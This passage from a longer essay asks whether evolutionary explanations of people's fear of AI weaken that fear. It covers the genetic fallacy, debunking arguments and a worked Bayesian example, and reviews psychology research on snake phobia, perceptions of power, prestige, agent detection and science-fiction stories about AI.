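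The best reply is that Clint and Gilbert describe different triggers. Clint writes about a vivid agent, such as a stranger with a weapon or a robot that stares back, and Gilbert about a danger that people know mainly from statistics. Evolution could have left people too afraid of the first and too calm about the second. Error management would make people oversensitive to signs of an enemy, but it can't make them react to a danger that gives no such signs.

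An experiment that Yudkowsky describes shows how both errors can occur together. Business students who were about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for insurance against terrorism. They offered an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home alone and only $7.44 for cover on the whole trip, which includes that flight. Presumably a flight brings a hijacking to mind and "the whole trip" doesn't. A related result comes from *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004), where people who relied on feeling responded to whether something was there at all but hardly to how much of it there was. (A later replication had mixed results.)

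Understood this way, the theory can be tested. An experimenter could tell everyone that an AI has a 5% chance of killing them, then describe it to one group as a named machine that watches them and to another as a row in a table of risks. If the first group were no more afraid than the second, that would be evidence against both Clint's and Gilbert's views. If the first group were more afraid, evolution would still be only one possible explanation, since people also learn from films to fear machines with names.

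The reply doesn't place AI on either side, because people encounter its risks both as vivid stories and as statistics. The sleepless woman read about a researcher who resigned in protest, but she also read a percentage. A public that reacts mainly to the vivid form could easily guard against the wrong thing. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's complaint that the US government protected particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism and took resources from emergency services that could have responded to any disaster. Lawmakers who made the same mistake with AI might ban armed robots from the streets but never require tests of a faceless system in a data centre.

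## Whether explaining a fear discredits it

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, published on 1 April 2017 by Ben Garfinkel and eight co-authors, including the physicist Max Tegmark, parodies arguments that superintelligence is impossible by replacing intelligence with size. It offers seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because a machine could be taller than a person and still weigh less. Garfinkel and his co-authors admit in a footnote that lamp posts exceed human size, but only "in narrow dimensions".

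The fourth proof closely resembles what the friend tells the sleepless woman:

1. Large members of a tribe could hurt others or steal their mates, so it paid to be wary of very large things.
2. Size matters much less today, but human psychology has had little time to adapt.
3. Technology is central to modern life, so many people have come to fear very large machines.
4. Evolution, rather than logic or evidence, is therefore the real source of the belief that such machines are possible.
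5. So the belief is false.

The first three steps could all be true, but the conclusion is false, as anyone who has stood next to a crane knows. The argument fails because it infers that the belief is false from where the belief came from. Even if inherited fear were the only reason anyone believed in large machines, cranes would be just as tall. The claim that the belief comes from evolution rather than evidence is also unsupported, since a person can inherit a wariness of large things and also have seen a crane.

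Philosophers call the mistake in the last step the genetic fallacy, treating a belief's origin as if it settled whether the belief is true. "Genetic" here refers to origins, not genes. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease that is supposed to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease led Marx to his theory of alienation, a critic would still have to find fault with his reasons for it. People can make the same mistake in favour of a fear, by arguing that a powerful AI must be dangerous because humans evolved to fear powerful strangers.

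But the origin of a belief sometimes matters. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky points out that people trust a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue because they know how its program searches for moves, not because they can check the move themselves. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. The dream alone would be a poor reason to believe in the ring, but chemists now have so much experimental evidence for the ring that the dream doesn't matter. Yudkowsky concludes that the origin of an idea deserves attention when there is little clear evidence either way. It is a fallacy to treat the origin as settling the matter when someone has given other reasons for the idea.

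### When a cause weakens a belief

A more careful friend wouldn't claim that the danger is unreal, only that the woman has no good reason to believe in it. This is a debunking argument, and Kahane sets out its structure:

1. Causal premise: some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. Epistemic premise: that process doesn't track the truth.
3. Conclusion: the person isn't justified in holding the belief.

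Roughly, a process tracks the truth if the beliefs it produces depend on the facts. Kahane's simplest example is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. The coin would land the same way whatever the facts were, so once she realises how she formed the belief, she should give it up. But she shouldn't adopt the opposite belief, because the coin flip is no evidence for that either.

Showing that a belief has a cause isn't enough to discredit it, because every belief has one. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”*, a psychology paper, cites a 1998 newspaper headline about a woman who thinks she believes in God when "it's just a chemical reaction" in her brain. Her belief that two and two make four also depends on chemical reactions in her brain.

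Finding one cause of a belief that has nothing to do with its truth is also not enough to discredit it. Kahane suggests that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. The causal premise holds only if the suspect process kept any better process from shaping the belief. Someone who wants to debunk a belief that AI is dangerous therefore has to show that fear produced the belief and that evidence and argument played no real part. In the parody, this claim appears as the fourth step without support.

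White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, also doubts that learning the cause of a belief weakens it as easily as people often assume. In his example, he believes that Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps cause his belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, the sleepless woman became worried because she read a safety researcher's estimate of the risk. Her friend could truthfully say "You just believe that because you read it in the news", but that alone wouldn't be an objection to her belief.

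### Moral beliefs and fear of lions

Philosophers have mostly applied evolutionary debunking to moral beliefs. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against value realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Her starting premise is that natural selection strongly influenced what people value. People who saw an action's danger to their own lives as a reason to do it, or who thought they ought to attack their children, would have left few descendants.

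Realists then have to say how this influence relates to the truth about value. If there is no relation, Street says, relying on evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Realists could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value. Street answers that there is a simpler explanation. People who felt they should look after their children left more surviving children, whether or not the feeling was correct.

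She concludes that realism is wrong, not that people should give up their values. Skarsaune (2011) replies in *Darwin and moral realism* that her dilemma adds nothing to realists' existing worries about how anyone could know moral truths.

Whoever is right about ethics, the argument doesn't carry over easily to fear. Street herself points out that an animal that notices a fire or a charging predator does better because the fire could burn it and the predator could eat it. An evolutionary explanation of the fear of lions therefore has to include the fact that lions kill people, whereas Street can explain moral feelings without referring to any moral truths. Even in the parody, people evolved to fear large members of their tribe because those members could hurt them.

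Kahane says that in ethics it hardly matters which evolutionary explanation is true, because a moral feeling that spread by chance would be even less likely to be accurate than one that selection favoured. It matters a great deal for fear, because a fear that selection favoured for picking out dangerous rivals was once at least somewhat accurate, whereas one that spread by chance may never have been.

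People can also check a fear without relying on anyone's feelings. For example, engineers can test whether an AI system disobeys its instructions. On Street's account, by contrast, people can test a value only against their other values, which selection influenced too. She compares this to "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

One part of the dispute over AI does resemble Street's case. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, Hanson accuses people of favouritism partly because they expect AIs to have values that would make the future worthless. Whether a future run by AIs would be worthless is a question of value. Street uses evolution to explain a related judgement, the deep human tendency to think that outsiders deserve worse treatment. Learning that explanation might well make people doubt their low opinion of such a future, but it would be much less help in judging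 whether an AI is going to kill them.

### How much the feeling is worth

Whether a feeling of alarm is evidence depends on how often people have it about dangerous systems and how often about safe ones. Suppose a woman thinks, before considering her feelings, that there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. Suppose also that 99% of dangerous systems would alarm her, along with 50% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be dangerous, and 99 of those would alarm her. So would 450 of the 900 safe ones. When she feels alarmed, the chance of danger is therefore 99 out of 549, or

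$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.99}{0.10 \times 0.99 + 0.90 \times 0.50} \approx 18\%$$

Now a critic convinces her that her alarm doesn't distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones. Perhaps she reacts to a humanlike voice, and safe systems are just as likely to have one. If half of each kind alarm her, she is alarmed by 50 dangerous systems and 450 safe ones. The chance that a system that alarms her is dangerous is then 50 out of 500, or 10%, the same as her starting estimate. The answer would be 10% for any rate of alarm, as long as the rate was the same for both kinds.

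The critic has removed only the eight percentage points that her alarm added, which returns her estimate to 10%. To lower it further, the critic would have to show that dangerous systems alarm her less often than safe ones do. That could happen if harmless robots frighten people more than dangerous software does. If she felt alarm at 50% of dangerous systems and 99% of safe ones, her alarm should lower her estimate to about 5%, which is still far from the certainty in the parody's last step.

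This assumes that the 10% estimate doesn't already account for whatever caused the alarm. If the woman is afraid only because she read the researcher's figure, her fear is no additional evidence. Raising her estimate from 10% to 18% would count the same figure twice.

Learning the origin of a fear can give someone a reason to lower her estimate of the danger, but she still needs the remaining evidence to judge how likely the danger is.

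### People with other reasons

Debunking works best against people whose only reason for fear is the feeling itself. Clint's essay should trouble someone who thinks AI is dangerous only because it gives them the creeps.

An evolutionary explanation of the fear also works against people who appeal to how widespread it is. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that if evolution gave everyone a certain attitude, everyone would have it even if it weren't justified, so the fact that everyone has it is no reason to think it justified. A reader of *The Genetic Fallacy* argued that when millions of people believe something, anyone who disagrees should want to know why they believe it, or else suspect that he is the crank. Evolution could explain why so many people fear AI, and someone who thinks AI is safe could then worry less about how many Americans told YouGov that it was likely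 to destroy humanity.

Debunking the fear doesn't weaken an argument that doesn't use the fear as a premise. Instrumental convergence, for instance, is a thesis about goals and planning, so a critic has to show what is wrong with the thesis itself. Yudkowsky gives the example of an asteroid strike, whose likelihood has to be estimated by studying astronomy and the record of past impacts, not by calling a novel about one apocalyptic and naive.

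The sleepless woman is somewhere in between, because she has more than a feeling but can't assess the technical arguments herself. She relies on the word of Evan Hubinger, the researcher in the news story. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that people get most of their beliefs from others in this way, and that they often reject what others say by attributing a bias to them. Because the woman depends on Hubinger's reliability, her friend could fairly ask whether he is biased.

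But an evolved fear that everyone shares is a poor answer to that question, because it can't by itself explain why two experts disagree. If humans inherit a fear of powerful agents, Yann LeCun and Hubinger both inherited it, yet LeCun has told readers not to fear the Terminator. The friend could reply that LeCun has overcome the fear and Hubinger hasn't, but this assumes that LeCun is right.

### Fear and the choice of arguments

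Fear could also matter less directly, by affecting which arguments people look for and which ones convince them. On Kahane's account, if the skin disease made Marx look for reasons to support his theory, and he found good ones, he could still have been justified in believing it. If it also made bad reasons look good to him, he was only rationalising. Yudkowsky warns in *The Genetic Fallacy* that once people have an idea, they tend to find support for it everywhere. He thinks that if they come to distrust its source, they should re-examine whatever came from it, but not simply switch to the opposite view.

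Small distortions could compound into a large one. Carlsmith reached his original estimate by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, each of which required judgement. In an argument with five steps, a calm person might give each step a 50% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then about 3%. If fear raises each probability to 60%, that chance rises to about 8%, although none of the five estimates looks unreasonable.

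This is probably the best way to use an evolutionary explanation against worried experts. But it is a claim about how particular people came to their views, and some of them describe the opposite order. Yudkowsky says he became worried only after further work on AI, and Harris says he reached his conclusion without feeling afraid. These recollections may be unreliable, and other worried people may well have been frightened first.

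Even where fear has distorted someone's judgement, a critic needs knowledge of AI to find the error. The critic has to say which of the five probabilities is too high and why, and the reason is unlikely to involve human ancestors.

### Hope and money

Hope could distort the same five steps in the other direction. If it lowers each probability from 50% to 40%, the combined probability falls to about 1%. Yudkowsky suggests that people may find the prospect of extinction so unpleasant that they search harder for arguments that it won't happen than for arguments that it will, but he cites no experiment that tests this.

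Money can have a similar effect without anyone lying. Another reader of *The Genetic Fallacy* imagined a scientist at a drug company who works hard to show that a new drug doesn't have the side effect most likely to stop its approval. The work is honest, but the scientist thinks about almost nothing else, and the drug turns out to have a different side effect that nobody considered. AI companies that test their own products could easily make the same mistake. Altman runs one of those companies, so anyone who dismisses the woman's fear because of its cause should be equally ready to dismiss his forecast of a gentle Singularity. People who study AI risk for a living also have a financial interest, since their funding depends on others taking the risk seriously.

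Kahane advises anyone who uses a debunking argument to check first that it doesn't apply to their own view. For example, the philosopher Peter Singer traces common opinions about abortion and euthanasia to two thousand years of Christianity. But Singer is a utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever produces the most good for everyone, and Nietzsche would have called that view a leftover of Christianity too.

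Clint's evolutionary explanation accounts for fear of AI, and Gilbert's could account for calm about it. If both are right and neither feeling depends on how dangerous AI is, the friend's calm is no better evidence than the woman's fear, and they will have to discuss AI itself to judge the danger.

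## Whether people have an evolved fear of powerful agents

Clint, Hanson and many of their critics assume that people inherit a fear of beings who could overpower them, but hardly anyone has tested this directly. Psychologists have studied the simpler fear of snakes for more than fifty years and still disagree about how much of it people inherit. Most experiments on powerful people measure whether participants notice power, which they can do without being afraid.

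### Snakes

In the early 1970s the psychologist Martin Seligman tried to explain why phobias of snakes and heights are much more common than phobias of electrical outlets. He proposed that natural selection had given people prepared learning, a readiness to learn some fears faster than others. A prepared fear should take very few bad experiences to learn, sometimes only one, and should be hard to remove through repeated harmless exposure or argument.

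Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, expanded this into the theory of a fear module, a brain system that responds to threats largely independently of the rest of the mind. On their account, it reacts most readily to dangers our ancestors faced, switches on automatically and resists conscious control. It has its own circuit, centred on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. If the sleepless woman's fear comes from such a module, her friend's advice to relax won't help her much.

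Ohman's laboratory showed some volunteers pictures of snakes or spiders and others pictures of flowers or mushrooms. It gave them an uncomfortable electric shock after the pictures and measured how much their skin sweated. Once the shocks stopped, the reaction to flowers and mushrooms soon faded, but the reaction to snakes and spiders persisted. A single shock was enough to produce a lasting reaction to the animals, while five were not enough for the flowers or mushrooms.

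Those volunteers had heard about snakes all their lives. Michael Cook and Mineka therefore turned to rhesus monkeys that had grown up in a laboratory and had never seen a snake or a flower. They edited a video of a frightened monkey so that it seemed to be reacting to a toy snake in one version and to artificial flowers in the other. Monkeys that watched the snake version became afraid of toy snakes, but those that watched the flower version didn't become afraid of flowers. Monkeys also learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit. They could still learn about flowers, and did so as easily as about snakes when the reward was food.

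This is the best evidence that selection prepared any particular fear. But laboratory-raised monkeys aren't afraid of snakes until they see another monkey's fear, so they inherit a readiness to learn the fear. A similar experiment with human toddlers didn't find a special readiness to fear snakes or spiders. Dubi and colleagues (2008) asked the mothers of 71 toddlers to look frightened or pleased at rubber toys, and the toddlers learned to avoid a flower or mushroom about as readily as a snake or spider.

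The experiments with shocks have a mixed record too. In *Åhs et al.’s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, Del Giudice re-examined a review in which only 10 of 27 tests had found that reactions to snakes and spiders lasted longer. He argues that this count is misleading because most of the studies were too small. A typical study had 54 participants and, depending on the assumptions, only a 27% to 54% chance of detecting what he considers a realistic effect. He concludes that the effect is probably real but small. It accounted for about 3.5% of the variation in people's reactions, or 1.2% when he left out the studies from Ohman's group, which may be too little to explain phobias.

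A later experiment also raises some doubt about whether the supposed module resists reasoning. People who heard that there would be no more shocks became less afraid of snakes and spiders, and their fear of guns fell by about as much.

### Guns, syringes and rabbits

If selection prepared people to fear snakes in particular, snakes should be easier to fear than modern things that are just as dangerous. Early comparisons supported this. When Hugdahl and Kärker (1981) gave shocks to 45 people, the reaction to pictures of snakes and spiders lasted longer than the reaction to pictures of electrical outlets. Another laboratory found a similar advantage for snakes over guns.

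In 1989, however, Hugdahl and Johnsen showed people a picture of a gun pointed straight at them and paired it with a loud noise. The reaction lasted about as long as the reaction to a snake paired with a shock. Ohman and Mineka reply that people reacted strongly to the pointed gun before they heard the noise, so the experiment may have taught them little. They accept that films and news can make a modern weapon frightening enough to trigger the fear module. They may well be right, but that would mean people can have a strong, fast fear of a modern object.

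Other researchers have measured attention with visual search tasks, in which people look for one kind of picture among several others. A faster response suggests that the picture attracts attention. In 2001 Ohman's group reported that people found snakes and spiders among flowers and mushrooms faster than they found flowers and mushrooms among snakes and spiders. The first experiment in the study had 25 participants.

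Comparing ancient threats with harmless things such as flowers can't show whether the age of a threat matters. Brosch and Sharma (2005), in *The Role of Fear-Relevant Stimuli in Visual Search*, compared old and new threats and found no special role for the old ones. Their results suggest that threats held people's attention more than they attracted it. Isabelle Blanchette (2006) found that people noticed guns and syringes at least as quickly as snakes and spiders. Fox, Griggs and Mouchlianitis, in *The Detection of Fear-Relevant Stimuli*, found much the same for guns and snakes in four experiments with 126 participants in all, and suggest that people notice whatever matters to them, whether or not it threatened their ancestors.

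If people can learn to notice guns as quickly as they notice snakes, speed alone can't show that they inherited either habit. A defender of the module could still say that people inherit the habit of noticing snakes even though they learn to notice guns, since similar behaviours can have different causes.

More recent experiments have had conflicting results even about the speed. *Does Threat Have an Advantage After All?* reports that people found both a snake and a gun faster than harmless objects, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers used three kinds of object in each category. *Spider vs. guns* found that spiders drew attention and guns didn't. However, its pictures showed the guns in people's hands and the spiders alone, which may have affected the result.

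The largest of these tests went against the theory. In *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, Zsido, Hout and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 224 participants. Earlier studies had mostly shown four to nine pictures at a time, so the researchers scattered 32 objects across the screen. They also made the target rare for some participants, because most people don't see snakes every day. Participants found snakes more slowly than rabbits, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. But rabbits may be easier to see. Participants also knew in advance which animal they were looking for, so the results are weak evidence about whether a snake would catch the eye of someone who wasn't looking for one.

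A snake's posture also seems to matter. Masataka, Hayakawa and Kawai (2010), in *Human Young Children as well as Adults Demonstrate ‘Superior’ Rapid Snake Detection*, asked 74 young children and adults to find a snake among flowers. The participants were faster to find snakes that were about to strike than snakes that were resting. An eye-tracking study described in *Towards an understanding of the cognitive mechanisms involved in threat processing* found that people in both Somaliland and the Czech Republic paid more attention to snakes in threatening postures. A resting viper is as venomous as one about to strike, so attention in these experiments depended partly on signs of an attack, and not only on how much harm the animal could do.

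### Infants who stare at spiders

Adults have had decades to learn what is dangerous, so some researchers have tested infants. In *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017) showed pictures to six-month-olds and measured their pupils, which widen with arousal. They matched the pictures' colour and brightness so that light wouldn't explain any difference. In 16 infants, pupils widened by an average of 0.14 mm for spiders and 0.03 mm for flowers. The same infants reacted equally to snakes and fish.

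The researchers wondered whether the reaction to snakes had carried over to the fish, so they showed only snakes to another 16 infants and only fish to 16 more. This time pupils widened by 0.29 mm for snakes and 0.17 mm for fish. The samples were small, and the difference between snakes and fish appeared in only one of the two attempts.

The psychologists Vanessa LoBue and Karen Adolph doubt that such reactions are fear. In their 2019 review, summarised in Child and Family Blog's *Fear of spiders, snakes & strangers come from parents, not evolution*, they propose a stricter test. An infant should show a negative emotion and at least one other response, such as avoidance or a faster heartbeat, and the response should grow with the threat. Wide pupils don't meet this standard, because pupils also widen with interest. In an earlier study by LoBue and colleagues, toddlers spent more time with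 live animals, including a snake and a spider behind a barrier, than with attractive toys.

Many adults are afraid of snakes, even where snakes hardly ever kill anyone. Sweden has only one native venomous snake, but *Preferential attentional engagement drives attentional bias to snakes in Japanese macaques* cites a survey there in which 5.5% of people had a fear of snakes strong enough to concern a clinician. This is a fairly good example of a fear that has outlived most of its usefulness, whatever mixture of inheritance and learning produced it.

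People with more experience of snakes also tend to fear them less. In *Fear inoculation among snake experts*, people who often handled snakes were less afraid of them than firefighters or students, and people who had been bitten were less afraid than those who hadn't. The researchers suggest that harmless exposure protects people against the fear, but people who are terrified of snakes also rarely choose to work with them, which could explain some of the difference.

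### Knowing who will win

A powerful agent needn't have any particular shape, so a prepared fear of one would have to respond to signs of power. Infants seem to understand such signs before they can talk. *Big and Mighty* (Thomsen et al., 2011) reports five experiments with 144 infants. The infants watched a large block and a small block, each with a face, cross a stage in opposite directions and bump into each other. One block then bowed and moved aside. Infants aged 10 to 13 months looked longer when the large block gave way, which suggests that they expected it to win. Eight-month-olds showed no such expectation.

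Pun, Birch and Baron (2016) tested numbers instead of size and found that infants aged 6 to 12 months expected an agent from a larger group to get past an agent from a smaller one. This supports the general finding but isn't an exact replication of the first experiment.

Toddlers also seem to know that a bully's power is less secure than a respected leader's. Margoni, Baillargeon and Surian (2018) showed 21-month-olds a character who gave an order to three others. When the character was a respected leader, the toddlers expected the group to keep obeying after he left. When he was a bully, they looked equally long whether the group obeyed or disobeyed after he left, which suggests they found both outcomes plausible.

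These experiments all show that infants recognize power, but none shows that they were afraid. The infants could also have learned to recognize power from experience, since everyone who picks up a ten-month-old, puts her to bed or takes a spoon away from her is much bigger than she is.

Adults imagine dangerous people as larger. Fessler, Holbrook and Snyder (2012) asked several hundred Americans to judge men's size and strength from photographs of their hands. The hands were similar in size, but participants thought men holding a pistol were about 17% bigger and stronger than men holding a caulking gun, a tool for sealing gaps. Men with a kitchen knife also seemed bigger than men with a paintbrush or a toy water pistol, so the effect doesn't depend on films about gunmen. In later experiments by Fessler and Holbrook, men tied to a chair thought an angry man in a photograph was bigger, and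 men with friends present thought an enemy was smaller.

People therefore seem to combine weapons, allies and their own helplessness into a single impression of how formidable an opponent is. Fessler and his colleagues think this happens partly because size has decided fights for millions of years, and partly because every child learns that bigger people win. Their experiments don't separate the two causes, and they measure people's estimates of size more than their fear.

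In a related experiment, described in *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning*, participants learned more easily that a large picture signalled something unpleasant than that a small one did. But the change in size made the object seem to come closer, and even a small, weak animal looks large up close, so the finding may not reflect a fear of powerful agents.

An AI in a data centre has no body whose size people can judge. People might still picture a formidable AI as a giant robot, or they might not sense its power at all. The experiments on size are consistent with either response, so they don't predict how frightened people will be of AI.

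### When power frightens people

Most of the evidence that people fear other people involves hostile ones. Ohman and Mineka describe a second use of the fear module, which evolved in groups where some members dominated others. A member who knew when to give way could avoid a fight. Ohman and Dimberg (1978) tested this idea by pairing shocks with angry, happy or neutral faces. Volunteers learned to react to all three, but only the reaction to angry faces persisted after the shocks stopped. However, an angry face mainly shows hostility rather than power, since a weak person can look as angry as a strong one.

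Navarrete and colleagues (2009) came closer to testing whether power affects fear. They shocked Black and White Americans as they looked at photographs of men and women of both races. After the shocks stopped, the learned fear of men of the other race lasted longest, while the fear of women of the other race faded. Navarrete and colleagues (2012) later found that people also learned fear readily for members of an invented group, so the bias doesn't require a history of racism. The bias is also easy to remove, since participants' learned fear of faces of another race disappeared when Mallan, Sax and Lipp (2009) told them there would be no more shocks.

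Sweating before an expected shock is reasonable evidence of fear, or at least of a defensive reaction. Men are on average stronger than women and commit most violence, so their power to do harm may explain why the fear of men lasted. But men of the participants' own race are just as strong, and the reaction to them faded, so power alone wasn't enough to make the fear last.

Toddlers make a similar distinction, preferring a winner that others yield to but not one that uses force. Thomas and colleagues (2018) showed them two puppets that wanted to cross a stage in opposite directions. When one puppet gave way, 20 of 23 toddlers reached for the winner. When the winner knocked the other puppet down, 18 of 22 reached for the loser.

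Adults who are afraid may even seek out powerful people for protection, though they would fear the same people as attackers. Snyder and colleagues (2011) found that women who were more afraid of crime had a stronger preference for aggressive and formidable partners.

The claim that people fear more powerful agents is therefore too broad. People seem to fear those who might use their power against them, and they suspect outsiders and angry people of this more than they suspect friends. Clint's own version, that wariness of hostile outsiders grows with their capability, fits this evidence fairly well. It also implies that the woman's fear should depend a lot on what she thinks an AI would want.

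### Agents that aren't there

Some psychologists think people also have an oversensitive detector of agents, which leads them to perceive minds behind noises, shadows and movements where there are none. As with error management, the reasoning is that mistaking the wind for an enemy usually does less harm than failing to notice a real one. Such a detector would help explain why people easily imagine ghosts and aliens, and perhaps why they see intentions in a computer program.

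People see agents easily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, and many thought the larger triangle was a bully. Michiel van Elk (2013) had people watch moving dots that sometimes formed a walking person. Those who believed in the paranormal were more likely to see a person when there wasn't one.

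The theory also predicts that people will perceive more agents that aren't there when they are in danger, because that is when missing a real one is worst. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) frightened participants in several ways and found little sign of this. Expectations may matter more. In a virtual forest designed by Andersen and colleagues (2019), people reported more beings that weren't there when they couldn't see well and the experimenters had led them to expect company. Any brain that uses expectations to interpret poor evidence could make this mistake, even without a special detector for agents.

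Some biologists raise a different objection, that an animal escapes sooner if it runs from a rustle without first working out whether something with a mind caused it, so selection might favour the simpler reaction.

Proof that people evolved a tendency to detect agents wouldn't show that they fear powerful ones. The tendency would explain why someone who hears a rustle thinks another person or animal is there, but it could be a friend. It is less relevant to chatbots, because they answer questions and carry out tasks. The serious dispute about chatbots is over what they will do, and someone can worry about that without believing they have minds.

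### Admiring the powerful

People are also drawn to some of those who have influence over them. *The Evolution of Prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) divides high status into dominance and prestige. A dominant person gets his way through force or threats, and others tend to avoid him. People seek out a prestigious person for his skills or knowledge. They watch and copy him, and do him favours so that he will let them stay close.

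Henrich and Gil-White think selection produced the second pattern after humans began to rely on learning from each other. A young hunter who stayed close to the best hunter in camp could learn in a season what would otherwise take years. Someone who feared everyone more capable than himself would have learned much less.

Cheng and colleagues (2013) studied dominance and prestige in 191 students who worked in small groups of strangers. Each group had to decide which supplies would be most useful after a crash on the Moon. Both dominant and prestigious members influenced the group's decisions, but only the prestigious ones were well liked. Another 59 people watched recordings of the groups, and an eye tracker showed that they looked more at dominant and prestigious members than at the others. People can pay attention to a high-ranking person whether they dislike or admire that person, so attention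 is poor evidence of fear.

A chatbot that helps someone understand a diagnosis is more like the skilled hunter than the bully. If people respond to it as they do to prestige, they will consult it more as it becomes more capable. That would be evidence against a general fear of superior intelligence, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot is safe, since people can also admire and copy someone who is misleading them.

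### Ganging up on the powerful

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm describes people resisting power together, rather than fleeing or admiring it. In 1993, after surveying 48 small societies, he argued that their members actively maintained their equality. They watched for anyone who tried to give orders and stopped him together, usually starting with criticism and ridicule. If that failed, they ignored him, drove him out or killed him. Boehm calls this a "reverse dominance hierarchy" because the weaker members jointly dominate the strong one.

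Richard Lee recorded an extreme case among the !Kung of southern Africa. A man named /Twi had killed several people, and the community finally ambushed him. According to Lee, the men shot him with poisoned arrows until he looked like a porcupine, and after he died, men and women stabbed his body with spears. In ordinary life, a joke was usually enough to keep someone in check. When a hunter brought back a large animal, the others complained about how thin it was so that he wouldn't start to think of himself as a chief.

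This is better evidence for an old wariness of power than most laboratory results, because these people worried about what a strong man might become. It also suggests that the feeling is partly resentment of being bossed around. A person with this disposition might react to a powerful AI by demanding laws and an off switch, without feeling terror.

Boehm's evidence is limited because he studied recent societies rather than ancestral ones. Some recent foragers, such as those on the Northwest Coast of North America, had chiefs and slaves, and Singh and Glowacki (2022) argue that ancestral societies were probably as varied as recent ones. Ganging up on a powerful agent also works only if the group can win. Weak people with spears can ambush and kill a strong person in his sleep, but a superintelligence might leave no such opportunity.

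### Are these just stories?

The evolutionary explanations of fear, admiration and resentment all sound plausible, but that doesn't show they are right. In *The Spandrels of San Marco*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) accused biologists of inventing a useful purpose for every trait and, when one story failed, inventing another. Their main example was the spandrel, a roughly triangular space that appears when a builder sets a dome on arches. Artists at San Marco in Venice filled these spaces with mosaics, but the architect didn't put them there to hold mosaics. Fear of powerful agents could likewise be a by-product of a general ability to learn what hurts and imagine it happening again.

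Ohman and Mineka accept that people misuse evolutionary arguments by declaring almost anything an adaptation after the fact. They answer that a hypothesis about the past is respectable if it predicts something new. They compare this to Newton's attraction, which nobody could see but which explained the paths of the planets. The experiment with edited videos provides such a test, because the monkeys could have learned to fear flowers and didn't. There is no equally good test of whether people evolved a fear of powerful agents.

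In *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2020), the philosopher Subrena Smith raises a harder problem, which she calls the matching problem. Suppose ancestral people had a mental mechanism that made them wary of strong outsiders, and people today have one that makes them wary of AI. To explain the modern mechanism by the ancestral one, a researcher has to show that they are the same mechanism, that people inherited it, and that it still does the job it was selected for. Smith thinks this is nearly impossible, because minds leave no fossils and the modern fear could come from a more general ability to learn.

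Evolutionary psychologists can reply that hearts leave hardly any fossils either, yet biologists have worked out what hearts are for from how they are built and from the hearts of other animals. The same method gives some support to the idea that fear of dominant individuals is old. Low-ranking rhesus monkeys commonly give way to high-ranking ones and bare their teeth at them as a sign of submission. But Deaner, Khera and Platt (2005) also found that male rhesus monkeys would give up fruit juice to look at pictures of high-ranking males, so even in monkeys, powerful individuals attract interest as well as fear.

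The comparison with monkeys makes it more plausible that people inherit some caution towards stronger members of their own species, but it doesn't solve Smith's problem for AI. A headline about a language model contains no physical threat signal, such as bared teeth, and a reader may become afraid because she understands the words.

Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist whose work on the amygdala helped inspire the fear module, now thinks researchers have confused the brain's defensive circuits with felt fear. He says the circuits detect threats and produce freezing, sweating and a faster heartbeat, while felt fear is a conscious experience that depends on other parts of the brain. Some evidence fits this separation. Feinstein and colleagues (2013) asked three people without working amygdalas to breathe air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide, and all three panicked.

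If LeDoux is right, the snake experiments are weaker evidence about fear than they seem. Ohman and Mineka acknowledge that sweating also reflects attention and general arousal. Evolution could have prepared the body's reaction to a looming attacker, while a person's dread of a future AI comes from memory and reasoning. Fanselow and Pennington (2018) reject this division between feeling and bodily reaction, and argue that a single system coordinates both the feeling and the behaviour. Neither side has shown that any such system responds to power in general.

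### Fear from films and stories

The main alternative to the idea that this fear is inherited is that people learn to fear AI from other people. Wilson, Rauwolf and Bryson argue in *Evolutionary Psychology and Artificial Intelligence* that people understand new things through the stories around them. Most people know little about how AI works, so they rely on shows like *Black Mirror*, articles about AI's feats and companies' publicity. The paper cites a 2017 study by Liang and Lee, in which people who had seen more science fiction were more afraid of AI, even after the researchers allowed for demographic differences.

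That is a correlation, and some people may watch films about murderous robots because the subject already fascinates or worries them. The history of the stories gives the cultural explanation somewhat more support. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers wipe out humanity. The play appeared long before anyone had built an electronic computer, so later audiences already knew this kind of story when computers arrived.

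Tlili (2025), in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives a more literary version, describing AI as a monster that reflects the anxieties and hopes of the culture that made it. One society may worry about lost jobs and another about surveillance. This interpretation is not based on data, but it can be tested. If fear of AI comes from culture, it should differ between societies with different stories, even when they use the same technology.

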